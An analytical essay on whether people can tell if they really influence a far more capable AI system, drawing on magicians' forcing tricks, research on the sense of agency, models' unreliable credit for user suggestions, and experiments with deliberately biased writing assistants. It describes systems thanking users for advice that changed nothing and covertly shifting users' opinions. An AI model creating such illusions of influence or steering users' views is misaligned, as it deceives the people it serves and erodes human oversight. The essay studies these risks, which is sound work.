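# Whether humans could tell if they really influence a far more capable system

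## What counts as influence, and what a feeling of it can show

Human influence over an AI system is the difference that a person's requests, advice or decisions make to what the system brings about. People who work with such systems often feel that they make a difference. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People cannot easily know how far to trust the feeling when the system is far more capable than they are, meaning that they cannot follow or check its plans and reasons without help.

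Suppose a woman manages blood stocks for a group of hospitals, and a far more capable system plans the deliveries. Before a holiday weekend, she advises it to put the northern clinics first. The system thanks her and replies that her advice improved the plan. On Tuesday she learns that no northern clinic ran short, and she reasonably feels that she helped. Whether she did depends on what would have happened if she had asked for something else, which she never saw.

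### Influence, success and freedom

Write Y for the outcome she asked for, here a weekend in which no northern clinic runs short. Her influence on Y is

$$P(Y \mid \text{she asks for } Y) - P(Y \mid \text{she asks for something else}),$$

keeping everything else about the situation fixed. If the northern clinics get through the weekend 95% of the time when she puts them first, and 93% of the time when she puts the southern clinics first, her influence is 2 percentage points. Her rate of success is 95%. The difference can also be negative, if her advice somehow makes the outcome she wants less likely.

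The measured influence of a user's request depends on whether it is compared with an opposite request or with no request. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) made the second kind of comparison. They gave language models a question together with a user's suggested answer, then asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four runs without it. If the model gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as non-influential, even though the user would have seen the model agree with her.

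The political theorist Brian Barry had separated the 95 from the 2 in a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. In his definitions, which Lukes and Haglund quote in *Power and Luck* (2005), luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a study of voting rules, describes success as the sum of the two. If a committee of three decides by majority and everyone votes at random, a member's vote is decisive half the time, but she gets her way three quarters of the time. If the rules ignored her vote, she would still get her way half the time. If the others happened to share her tastes, she would nearly always get her way, with or without a vote.

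"Luck" is a slightly misleading word because it suggests accident. The political scientist Keith Dowding described capitalists as systematically lucky, since governments look after their interests without being asked. Lukes and Haglund object that when someone's interests match outcomes again and again, chance cannot be the whole explanation, and one should look for the power that sustains the match. Similarly, if the system reliably protects the northern clinics' blood stocks, that is presumably because of how somebody built it, and the 93% is luck only in the sense that the manager's request did not produce it.

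Barry's "power" is the range of opposition a person could overcome, not just whether she was decisive on one occasion, so the 2 points alone don't show how much power she has. Suppose the system had been inclined to favour the south, leaving the north with a 40% chance. Her request might then have raised it to 95%, or to 41%. In the first case she has a lot of power that she had no occasion to use this weekend, and in the second she has almost none. She couldn't tell which was true from a weekend when the system already favoured the north.

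Influence matters even when things go well, because success without it lasts only as long as the other party's plans happen to suit us. *Success versus decisiveness* argues that voters may have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about having been crucial to it, and that seems right for a single decision. But even repeated success can be luck. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly limits its definition of control to goals that are "not a foregone conclusion". Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, for example, even though the sun rises when we want it to.

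Being free to choose one's input does not show that the input has any influence. The manager could have typed anything she liked, whether or not it mattered. A right of refusal does not settle the question either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI produced does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models a system that can only give advice. The person follows the advice with probability ε on each round, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Messages can build reliance, which raises ε. If each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap between ε and 100%, and nothing reduces reliance, ε rises from zero to 65% in ten rounds, though she is as free to refuse in the tenth round as in the first. Oberman's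 everyday example is a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. He describes the equation for reliance as a deliberate caricature, so the 65% is an illustration rather than an estimate of anyone's behaviour, but the model does show how a person can be free in every exchange while her influence over the whole series shrinks.

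### What a person can go on

People judge their influence from the inside when they use only their own experience, their memory, and the system's output to them. For the blood-stock manager, this includes her memory of the advice and of earlier weekends, the thanks, any explanation of the plan, and the Tuesday report. It excludes a rerun of the same weekend with different advice, an outside auditor's comparison of many managers, and any inspection of the system's workings by people who can understand them.

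Memory can still give some evidence of influence. Someone who asks for a letter in French and gets French, then asks for German and gets German, has excellent grounds for thinking that she influences the language of the letter, because she has seen the output change with her request. This works because she can see the output and easily compare the two cases. Memory would not reveal a 2-point effect on shortages, because telling 95% from 93% with ordinary statistical confidence (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes about 2,200 weekends of each kind.

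People's memory of who contributed what is also easy to change. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a method for tracing who had shaped the goals of a piece of work done with a language model. When participants saw such an analysis, their ratings of contributions shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge their AI-assisted work. That is probably part of the explanation, but a shift that large might also mean that people defer to an official-looking analysis, which would also be a reason to doubt their unaided judgement.

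### How much the feeling should move a belief

A feeling of influence is evidence of influence only to the extent that people feel it more often when they have influence than when they do not. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the feeling when people have influence by its probability when they do not. Because influence comes in degrees, one must first set a threshold for what counts, such as a request that changed the outcome's probability by at least ten percentage points.

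Suppose half of 1,000 people were influential by that standard, and that people feel influential 90% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they are not. Then 450 influential people and 400 others have the feeling. Someone who knows only that she has it has a 450 in 850 chance of having been influential, or about 53%, up from 50%. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and she would need a ratio of 19 to get from 50% to 95%. Not having the feeling would be stronger evidence, since only 50 of the 150 people without it, or a third, were influential.

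If a system is equally likely to make people feel influential whether or not they influence it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the feeling does not change the prior probability that the influence is real. Having the feeling a hundred times adds little evidence if the same habit of the system, such as thanking everybody, causes it every time.

The 90 and the 80 are made up, but experiments do suggest that the second number, how often people without influence feel they have it, can be well above zero. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a study that gave people buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content intelligently. The buttons gave them no real control but still increased their feelings of control and their trust in the system. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites similar findings, and experiments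 with a card trick suggest the same thing. These results don't establish the ratio between the two numbers, which also depends on how people feel about controls that work.

There is decent evidence, though, that people can judge their own influence when a machine helps them decide. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort rectangles into two overlapping groups, long and short, aided by a red or green light from an automatic classifier. They measured each student's contribution as the share of the uncertainty about her choices that remained once one knew the colour of the light. A student who always followed the light would score zero, and one who ignored it would score 100%. The students' own ratings of their contribution, given afterwards, tracked the measured values quite well on average. Students who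 were poor at the task rated themselves 4.3 out of 7 with a weak classifier and 2.5 with a strong one.

So felt and measured contribution can go together, but the conditions here were about as favourable as they could be. Every student saw the rectangle for herself, saw the light separately, pressed the final button, and learned after each of 100 trials with each classifier whether she had been right. Even then, measured contribution was not the main influence on the ratings, which depended most on how good the students thought the classifier was. This suggests that a system could change people's sense of their own contribution by looking better or worse than it is.

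The blood-stock manager can also consider whether the system says it used the manager's suggestion. Zhou and colleagues tested how reliable such reports are by asking eleven leading language models to name any supplied information that their answers relied on. Nine of them credited the user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases in which it had changed the answer. Of the other two, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, while GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. If the manager started out thinking there was a 50% chance of having influenced the answer, credit from GPT-5 mini would raise that to 52% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1), and credit from GPT-5.5 would raise it to 71% (a ratio of about 2.4). Credit is therefore modest evidence of influence when it comes from GPT-5.5 and close to none when it comes from GPT-5 mini.

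Zhou and colleagues used the results of the reruns to train four smaller open models to give credit only where removing the suggestion would have changed the answer. Averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, these models were right 85–90% of the time, compared with at most 66% for the eleven untrained ones. If the models err equally often on both kinds of suggestion, 86% accuracy means a ratio of about 6. However, the test used mostly short factual questions, which are much simpler than a delivery plan. A user who reads "I relied on your suggestion" also cannot tell from that sentence whether the model had this training.

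### Would she believe it anyway?

This argument is close to a condition in Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge, which holds that knowledge has to track the truth. According to Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020), his analysis is that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. The third requirement is called the sensitivity condition. If the thanks and the good weekend would have come even if the manager's advice had made no difference, she would still have believed that it had. Her belief then fails the sensitivity condition, so on Nozick's account it is not knowledge even if it is true.

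A standard objection to sensitivity is that it excludes knowledge by induction. A man posts a letter in a town where the post has never failed him, and two days later he believes it has arrived. He would believe this even if the letter had been lost, yet most people would still say he knows it has arrived. For such reasons, many philosophers have replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires, roughly, that the belief could not easily have been false.

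If the objection is right, and the manager's advice had changed the plan on hundreds of past weekends, she might know that it did so this time, even if she would have believed it anyway. But the man with the letter knows that his past letters arrived. She would need a similar record of weekends on which something other than the feeling of influence had established that her advice changed the plan. In any case, the likelihood argument does not depend on Nozick being right about knowledge, because it concerns only how far a piece of evidence should move a belief.

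### Why capability matters

A more capable system can leave a person less to add. In Douer and Meyer's model, a skilled judge who makes the best possible use of a weak classifier contributes 87%, while a poor judge who makes the best possible use of a strong one contributes 12%. In the experiment, the poor judges contributed 46%. This was more influence than was good for their results, because they separated the two groups of rectangles less well than the classifier did alone.

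However, a capability gap alone does not determine how much influence a person has. When the strong classifier weighed false alarms and misses very differently from its user, the model's figure for the same poor judge rose from 12% to 73%, because she now had a reason to overrule the classifier. A capable system that follows instructions may also give a person more influence than a less capable one, since it can deliver whichever outcome she picks.

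The effect on her evidence is more worrying. A stronger system can better predict what she will ask for, so the outcome may match her request without either depending on the other. It can better control which options and results she sees. It can also give her a convincing explanation, which she cannot check, of how her advice entered the plan. Oberman notes that a message can deepen a person's reliance while recommending what she was going to do anyway, so a check on whether each message changed her behaviour would find nothing. The system need not aim to deceive her. It could be enough that people like to feel consulted and that developers train systems on what people like. A weaker system tends to make noticeable mistakes, such as thanking her for advice that the plan visibly ignores. With more capability those mistakes can disappear, and the likelihood ratio of everything she sees falls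 towards 1 unless somebody has trained the system to report the difference, as Zhou and colleagues did with theirs.

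## A card trick in which the choice changes nothing

A magician who is no cleverer than the audience can make people feel that they influenced an outcome when they didn't. Magicians call their techniques for this forces. In *Mind control trick*, Pailhès and Kuhn, two psychologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, distinguish decision forces from outcome forces. In a decision force, the magician nudges the spectator towards a particular card, for example by showing it slightly longer than the others, and she gets whichever card she picks. In an outcome force, she chooses freely but gets the same card whatever she does, so any influence she feels is an illusion.

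### The Criss-Cross force

The Criss-Cross is an outcome force. The magician starts with a card she knows on top of the pack. The spectator lifts off as many cards as he likes and puts them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the pack crosswise on top of his pile and asks him something, such as his name. Then she lifts the upper pile away and tells him to take the top card of the lower pile, as if it were the one he had cut to. The card he cut to is actually on top of the pile in her hand. The card he takes is the one that was on top of the pack from the start, and it would be the same however many cards he had lifted.

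Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tested the trick on 60 people in a university cafeteria. Thirty got the forced card. For the other 30, the experimenter crossed the piles the other way round, so that the card in the middle was the one they had cut to. Before looking at the card, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how free they had felt to cut where they liked and how much control they had felt over the card they got.

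Felt freedom averaged 78.3 and felt control 46.8, and control ratings were about the same in both groups. These ratings were 3.79 times as probable if real influence made no difference to felt control as if it made some (the Bayes factor), which is moderate evidence of no difference. With so few people, a true difference of nearly half a standard deviation is still plausible. If it were that large, and ratings followed a bell curve, 59% of people with influence would feel more control than average, compared with 41% of people without it. Feeling more control than average would then raise a 50% chance of having had influence to 59%.

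Only two of the thirty people with the forced card realised that their cut had made no difference, even after the experimenter revealed that she already knew the card. The other 28 did not necessarily feel in control. An average rating of 47 suggests plenty of doubt, and people often explained low ratings by saying that the experimenter had told them which card to take, or that they couldn't see its face. But these reasons applied just as well to the people who really had cut to their card. Their cut determined which card they got, but they could not have aimed for the queen of hearts. So the experiment compared no influence with influence that people could not direct. That difference is probably harder to feel than the difference between no influence and the kind people usually want.

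Magicians have a theory of why the trick works, and it seems to be wrong. When Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed 91 of them, they gave the most weight to the pause before the spectator takes the card and to the distraction during it. But in a second experiment, with 90 people, removing the distraction or the whole pause made no difference. Only four people saw through the trick, at least one of them in each version. Most people also misremembered the sequence when the experimenter asked them to repeat it. (It follows that someone can produce an illusion of influence reliably without understanding how it works, and presumably a system could too.)

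In the third experiment, with 60 people, the experimenter numbered the backs of the cards, so that anyone could see they had received the original top card. Five of the people who saw the Criss-Cross (17%) noticed. Fourteen noticed when she didn't cross the piles and just pointed to the original top card after the cut. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people mentally replace an unfamiliar procedure with a familiar one, in which you get the card you cut to, a process psychologists call attribute substitution. This fits the false memories, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the plain cut is hardly unfamiliar and more than half the people who saw it were still fooled. They typically said that they had expected to get the card they cut to and had paid no attention to the numbers.

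People who worked out the trick reported less control than people who did not, so the feeling of control depends at least partly on what people believe about how the card reached them. The feeling is reliable if that belief is right, but the user of a far more capable system has to form her beliefs about a process she cannot follow.

### The Equivoque

The Equivoque, or magician's choice, relies on the magician not saying beforehand what a choice will mean. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn used a row of four cards and always forced the third from the participant's left. The experimenter asked the participant to touch two cards. If the third card was one of them, she took away the other two. If it wasn't, she took away the two the participant had touched. Either way, the third card and one other remained. She then asked the participant to touch one of these, and kept it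 if it was the third card or removed it if it wasn't. Because she only ever said "touch", she could treat a touch as selecting a card or rejecting it, as needed.

The first experiment had 101 participants, and the researchers analysed ratings from 97. On average, people rated how free they felt at 80.3 out of 100 and how much impact they felt they had on the final card at 53.1. Nobody saw through the trick. For 46% of participants, the experimenter kept what they touched in one round and discarded it in the other. These participants felt no less impact than those whose touches she treated consistently.

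Participants rated how much impact they felt they had at a moderate 53 on average, but the ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Participants often explained that they could not have had much impact with only four cards on the table. That is a sensible reason for a low rating, but it does not explain why their real impact was zero.

The second experiment repeated the trick three times in a row with 50 people. Felt impact averaged 53.9 and did not fall significantly. Felt freedom did fall, although people were just as free the third time as the first. Pailhès and colleagues suggest that people sensed something outside their control without being able to say what it was. If so, their sense of freedom was partly informative, but they did not connect it with their impact on the outcome. Boredom might also explain the fall in felt freedom.

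The repetitions offered much better evidence than the feeling did. If a participant's touches had really selected a card, and she had touched at random, there was only a 1 in 16 chance that the same position would survive all three times. If she began by thinking it equally likely that her touches mattered and that the experimenter was always saving one position, she should have been about 94% sure after three rounds that the position was fixed. This only works if she varied her touches, because touching the same cards every time would give the same result on either theory. The average rating suggests that few people used this evidence.

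In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the cards with four holiday destinations and forced Paris. Of the 84 participants, 40 went through the Equivoque. The experimenter told the other 44 that they would get Paris before asking them to touch destinations. Felt impact averaged 61.8 with the Equivoque and 44.3 when participants had been told the outcome in advance.

People who had heard the outcome in advance still rated their impact at 44, partly because 11 of the 44 people in that group forgot the announcement. These 11 agreed slightly more strongly than the Equivoque group that they had chosen the destination themselves (64.1 compared with 59.1). But the difference between the groups became clearer when the researchers left them out, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect of the trick. Others may have counted touching as an impact, or picked a number near the middle because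 they found the question strange. A rating of 53 on such a scale therefore doesn't mean that someone felt about half in control, and the gap of 17.5 points between the groups is a better measure of what the trick adds.

Some people in the Equivoque group touched Paris in both rounds, and they agreed especially strongly that they had chosen it. But they would have got Paris whatever they picked, so what they experienced as choice was luck in Barry's terms.

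Ratings seem to be higher when a choice really determines the outcome. In a decision force called the position force, the magician lays out four cards and asks the spectator to push one forward. About 60% of people take the third from their left, which is the easiest to reach for most right-handers, but anyone who pushes a different card gets that one. Pailhès and colleagues note that people rated their control at 82 on average, far above the ratings for either outcome force. They suspect that seeing the experimenter handle the cards lowers the ratings in outcome forces, even though participants do not mention it. The comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weak evidence that felt control carries some information.

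### Why people feel influence they do not have

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer afterwards that they caused something, rather than perceiving it directly. According to the review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, his theory of apparent mental causation is that people feel they caused an event when an intention came before it (priority), fitted it (consistency) and was its most likely cause (exclusivity).

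Wegner's best-known evidence is the "I Spy" study, which he ran with Thalia Wheatley in 1999. A participant and the experimenters' confederate moved a computer mouse together, steering a cursor around a screen full of small objects. After about 30 seconds they stopped, and the participant rated the stop. *Conscious intention* describes the scale as running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". On some trials the confederate alone had decided where to stop. Participants rated these stops as more intended if they had heard the object's name through headphones shortly beforehand.

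The card tricks meet Wegner's conditions too. The spectator cuts before receiving the card, the card seems to come from where he cut, and he sees nothing else that could have determined it. The third condition is harder to meet when someone advises a far more capable system, because the system is an obvious alternative cause. This might make people feel less influential than the spectators do. But if the system thanks them and says their advice improved the plan, it gives them a reason to believe they influenced the outcome.

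Wegner went further and claimed that conscious intentions never cause our actions. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, replies that the illusions do not show this. Wegner's argument assumes that all actions come about in the same basic way, so that if automatic processes produce some actions, they produce virtually all of them. Mele sees no good reason to accept this assumption, since many actions could result from conscious intentions and automatic processes together.

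Mele's objection also limits what the card tricks can show about influence. They show that people who have no influence can often feel that they do, but not how common that mistake is in ordinary life. Magicians deliberately create unusual cases in which the normal signs of influence mislead, so someone who is wrong about a forced card may still be right about nearly everything else she thinks she caused that day.

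Other critics doubt that the sense of agency comes entirely from inference. In the rival comparator model, the brain predicts how an action will feel and look, and the sense of agency arises when the prediction matches what happens. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, argues that inference after the fact cannot easily explain effects such as sensory attenuation, in which people perceive sensations they produce themselves as weaker. The review favours models that combine prediction with inference.

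That combination helps to explain why outcome forces work. Pailhès and Kuhn point out that a spectator cannot predict what will follow from choosing a face-down card, or from touching one without knowing whether it will stay on the table. With no prediction to compare the result against, he has to infer whether his choice mattered, and the magician can mislead him. A person who asks a system for a letter in French can predict what she should see, but if she advises it on a delivery plan she can't follow, she may have no idea what difference her advice should make.

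People sometimes miss a mismatch they could have noticed. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. Pailhès and Kuhn recount that most people failed to notice and gave elaborate reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall's group called this choice blindness. Here the experimenter hides the switch, whereas the Criss-Cross and the Equivoque card forces happen in full view. The finding suggests that a person's detailed explanation of a choice is not good evidence that she made it.

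In later experiments, people whose photographs the experimenters had swapped came to prefer the face they had been given. Pailhès and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find one. People who thought they had chosen Paris liked it no better than people who had been assigned it. This may be because people were asked to justify their supposed choices in the photograph experiments but not in the holiday experiment.

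### Influence without the feeling

People can also have influence and fail to feel it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes a feeling of agency, which people have without reflecting, from a judgement of agency, which they reach by thinking about what happened. A rating scale can measure the judgement. To measure the feeling, the researchers used intentional binding, which is people's tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and the event it causes as shorter than it was.

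The first study analysed data from 35 of its 36 participants. Each participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. A computer then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, but overestimated the gap between the spoken direction and the movement. Their estimates of the gap between the beep and the spoken direction showed no clear error either way. Nothing depended on where the square went, so participants had little reason to care about it.

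The second study removed the beep and turned the task into a game. Fifty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 47. In one condition, participants pressed a left or right arrow key, the computer repeated the direction aloud, and a small ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants underestimated the gap between key press and voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the gap between voice and movement by about 31 milliseconds, though this was not significantly different from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's command but not over the final movement. Whether the participant or the computer chose the direction made no significant difference to either estimate.

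Participants judged their influence much better in this task. After each set of 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly judged themselves in control when they had chosen the direction and won points, and mostly not in control when the computer had chosen at random, even if its move won points. So they did not simply take credit for success. When they chose, they knew that pressing the other arrow would have sent the ghost the other way.

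The results suggest that people felt less agency over the ghost's movement than over the computer's voice, but they are weaker evidence that people felt none over the movement. The second gap ran from the voice to the movement, so it measured how closely people linked two things the computer did, and only indirectly how closely they linked the movement to their own key press. Didion and colleagues also did their main analysis on what remained of each error after they subtracted the part that the length of the gap predicted. These remainders normally average zero over all the trials, so if people shorten one gap more than average, the other will tend to look stretched. However, they report that the raw errors in the first study showed a similar pattern.

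Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that encourage people to reflect on their responsibility, since they may not feel it instinctively. That makes sense when people can see how their instruction relates to the result, as the players could over many trials. Reflection would not have helped most of the people who took the forced card, because they would have been reflecting on a false memory. Reflection can also be easy to sway. Didion and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall in which people acted together with a computer. The participants showed no implicit sign of the shared agency that pairs of people had shown, but they reported causing the outcome when the experimenters told them they had.

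### How far the card tricks carry over

The participants in both sets of card experiments knew they were taking part in a study of magic tricks. Most were fooled anyway, so a general suspicion of trickery is not much protection. Knowing about the magic may also have lowered their ratings, in which case people who do not expect a trick would feel more influence than these participants did.

A magician has an easy task. She needs to fix one outcome for about a minute, and the spectator has no reason to prefer one card over another. People who instruct an AI system usually want something in particular, so they would soon notice if it ignored their requests and always produced the same thing. But Pailhès and colleagues report that they built the Equivoque into an online game, where players felt in control of a story that they did not control. This suggests that the illusion can outlast a single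 trick, though the players may have been happy to go along with it.

The Equivoque would be easier to adapt to real work than the Criss-Cross, because instructions are often vague. Suppose the blood-stock manager asks the system to put the northern clinics first. The system could count an earlier delivery, a larger delivery or priority access to the emergency reserve as following her advice, and one of these may well have been in the plan already. She could guard against this by saying beforehand what should change. Similarly, if the experimenter in the card trick had promised to keep whatever people touched, random touches would have left the third card on the table only a quarter of the time.

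A system could also give people exactly what they ask for while influencing what they ask for, as a magician does with a decision force. Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose*, had a professional magician try two such forces on 31 people. One worked on 14 of them and the other on 17. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), people rated their choices at 0.14 when a force had worked and 0.11 when it had not, a difference that was not significant.

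In the laboratory, people did slightly better. Shalom and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a magician riffling through a pack, and the viewers picked the card that was visible for longest 21% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Across pairs of choices, one favoured by the longer display and one not, people rated the favoured one as feeling more forced about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the 20 were fairly accurate, while five did little better than guessing. Cards shown for more than about 200 milliseconds made people feel forced, but between 120 and 200 milliseconds a longer display made people nearly ten times as likely to choose a card without making them feel any less free.

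## A writing assistant that moves the writer's opinion

A system can also act earlier than the Criss-Cross and the Equivoque do, by changing what a person wants and then giving it to her. A writing assistant that completes a writer's sentences is a good test case because she can change every word, and researchers can measure her opinion separately from her text.

### The experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other. Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society,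 compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved people's opinions the other way by a similar amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Laziness explains only part of this. People who finished quickly wrote posts that leaned further towards the assistant's side, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also wrote posts that leaned that way. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

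Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote unaided. Everyone then took a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

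On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. The roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions shifted too. They were not a random sample, but that probably doesn't explain their shift. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none should, if anything, have started further from its position.

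The assistant also shifted people's opinions more than the list did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of its influence comes from getting people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. People may also pay more attention to an argument that appears in the middle of their own sentence than to a list they read beforehand. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds.

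In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers biased the assistant, now based on GPT-4, in a liberal or conservative direction depending on the topic. For example, if someone typed "In my view", it might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote unaided did not.

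These shifts are fairly small, and the researchers measured them only in the short term. The participants wrote for online studies, on topics someone else had picked, and may have cared less about what they wrote than people usually do. The biggest reason for caution is that the researchers deliberately biased the assistants. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, which is presumably far more one-sided than an ordinary product.

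Ordinary products are biased too. In a cross-cultural experiment listed by the US National Science Foundation, 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without a model that favoured Western norms, and its suggestions pulled the Indian writers towards Western styles. This was a change of style rather than opinion, but people may use the same assistant every day for years, so a single session could understate the effect.

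### What the writers noticed

Dolan reports that most people with a biased assistant rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. About three quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 study, 34% of people who already agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it.

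Many of those who denied being influenced in 2023 may have been right, since only about 10 in every 100 answers would have to change to raise the share who think social media is good from 35% to 45%. It is harder to say the same of the later study, where opinions shifted by half a point. If nobody moved by more than one point, at least half the participants must have moved, and many of them must have considered the suggestions balanced.

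Jakesch and colleagues also asked people, at the end, what they had thought about social media before the task. These recollections had shifted too, by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for people's current opinions. If the two figures are comparable, someone who compared her current opinion with the one she remembered would miss most of the change.

Telling people about the bias did not help either. In the second of the newer experiments, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, and neither group shifted noticeably less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). He now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. That seems sensible, because it gives him a record of his opinion from before the assistant could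 affect it. If his opinion then changed, the record would not show him why. He would also need to know how much people's opinions drift without an assistant.

Some influence is easy to see when people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. A writer who reads a suggestion before making up her mind has no first answer to compare with her final one.

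Biased writing assistants usually seem to influence people without their noticing. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their sessions with a biased assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the assistant's ideas. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the result, but a writer can't tell from being able to remove an idea whether she would have had it on her own.

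### Influence over a text one was led to want

Suppose a writer has a 40% chance of supporting a policy if she writes alone and a 55% chance if she writes with a biased assistant. The published text supports the policy if she does and opposes it if she doesn't. Changing her view while keeping everything else fixed would always change the text, so her influence over it is 100 percentage points, the maximum. The assistant's influence over the same text is 15 points.

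These two kinds of influence don't compete with each other. If the assistant affects the text only through her view, then

$$\text{assistant's influence on the text} = \text{its influence on her view} \times \text{her influence on the text}.$$

Here the assistant's influence is 15 points × 100%, or 15 points. If an editor sometimes overruled the writer, so that her influence fell to 50 points, the assistant's would fall to 7.5. A text that follows the writer more closely therefore also passes on more of whatever influenced her.

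Out of 100 such writers, 55 publish a text in favour of the policy. If the assistant turned nobody against the policy, 40 of the 55 would have supported it anyway and 15 would not have. All 55 can truthfully say that the text expresses their opinion, and that they would have written something else if their opinion had been different. But none of them can tell from this whether she is one of the 15.

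The assistant reduces the influence of the opinion the writer had before using it. If it were so persuasive that everyone who used it ended up supporting the policy, each writer's view at the moment of writing would still determine her text, as the spectator's pick determines her card in a decision force, but her view from the week before would make no difference. So whether a person has influence can depend on which of her inputs we vary. Varying the opinion she had before she used the system is often more informative than varying the request she typed.

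### Informed or steered

But every opinion has outside causes, such as parents, newspapers and friends, and nobody concludes from this that people have no influence over what they write. If an outside cause were enough to cancel someone's influence, a doctor who explained the risks of an operation would take away the patient's say in whether to have it.

The doctor would have said something else if the risks had been different, but the biased assistant in the first of the newer experiments would have favoured standardized testing whatever the evidence showed. The side it took was therefore no evidence about testing, although its suggestions could still contain facts the writer didn't know. Juries also learn from barristers, who argue for a fixed side, but a jury knows that a barrister is paid to take that side, and it hears from the other side as well.

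It also matters whether an opinion changes because of an argument's content or its delivery. The list of arguments is a rough test of this. If people had responded only to the content, the list should have worked about as well as the assistant, but it worked less well. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier preprint of the same study, concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence. Jakesch and colleagues point out that arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas posts in their study leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. That is weaker evidence, since someone could read a convincing suggestion before finishing her first sentence.

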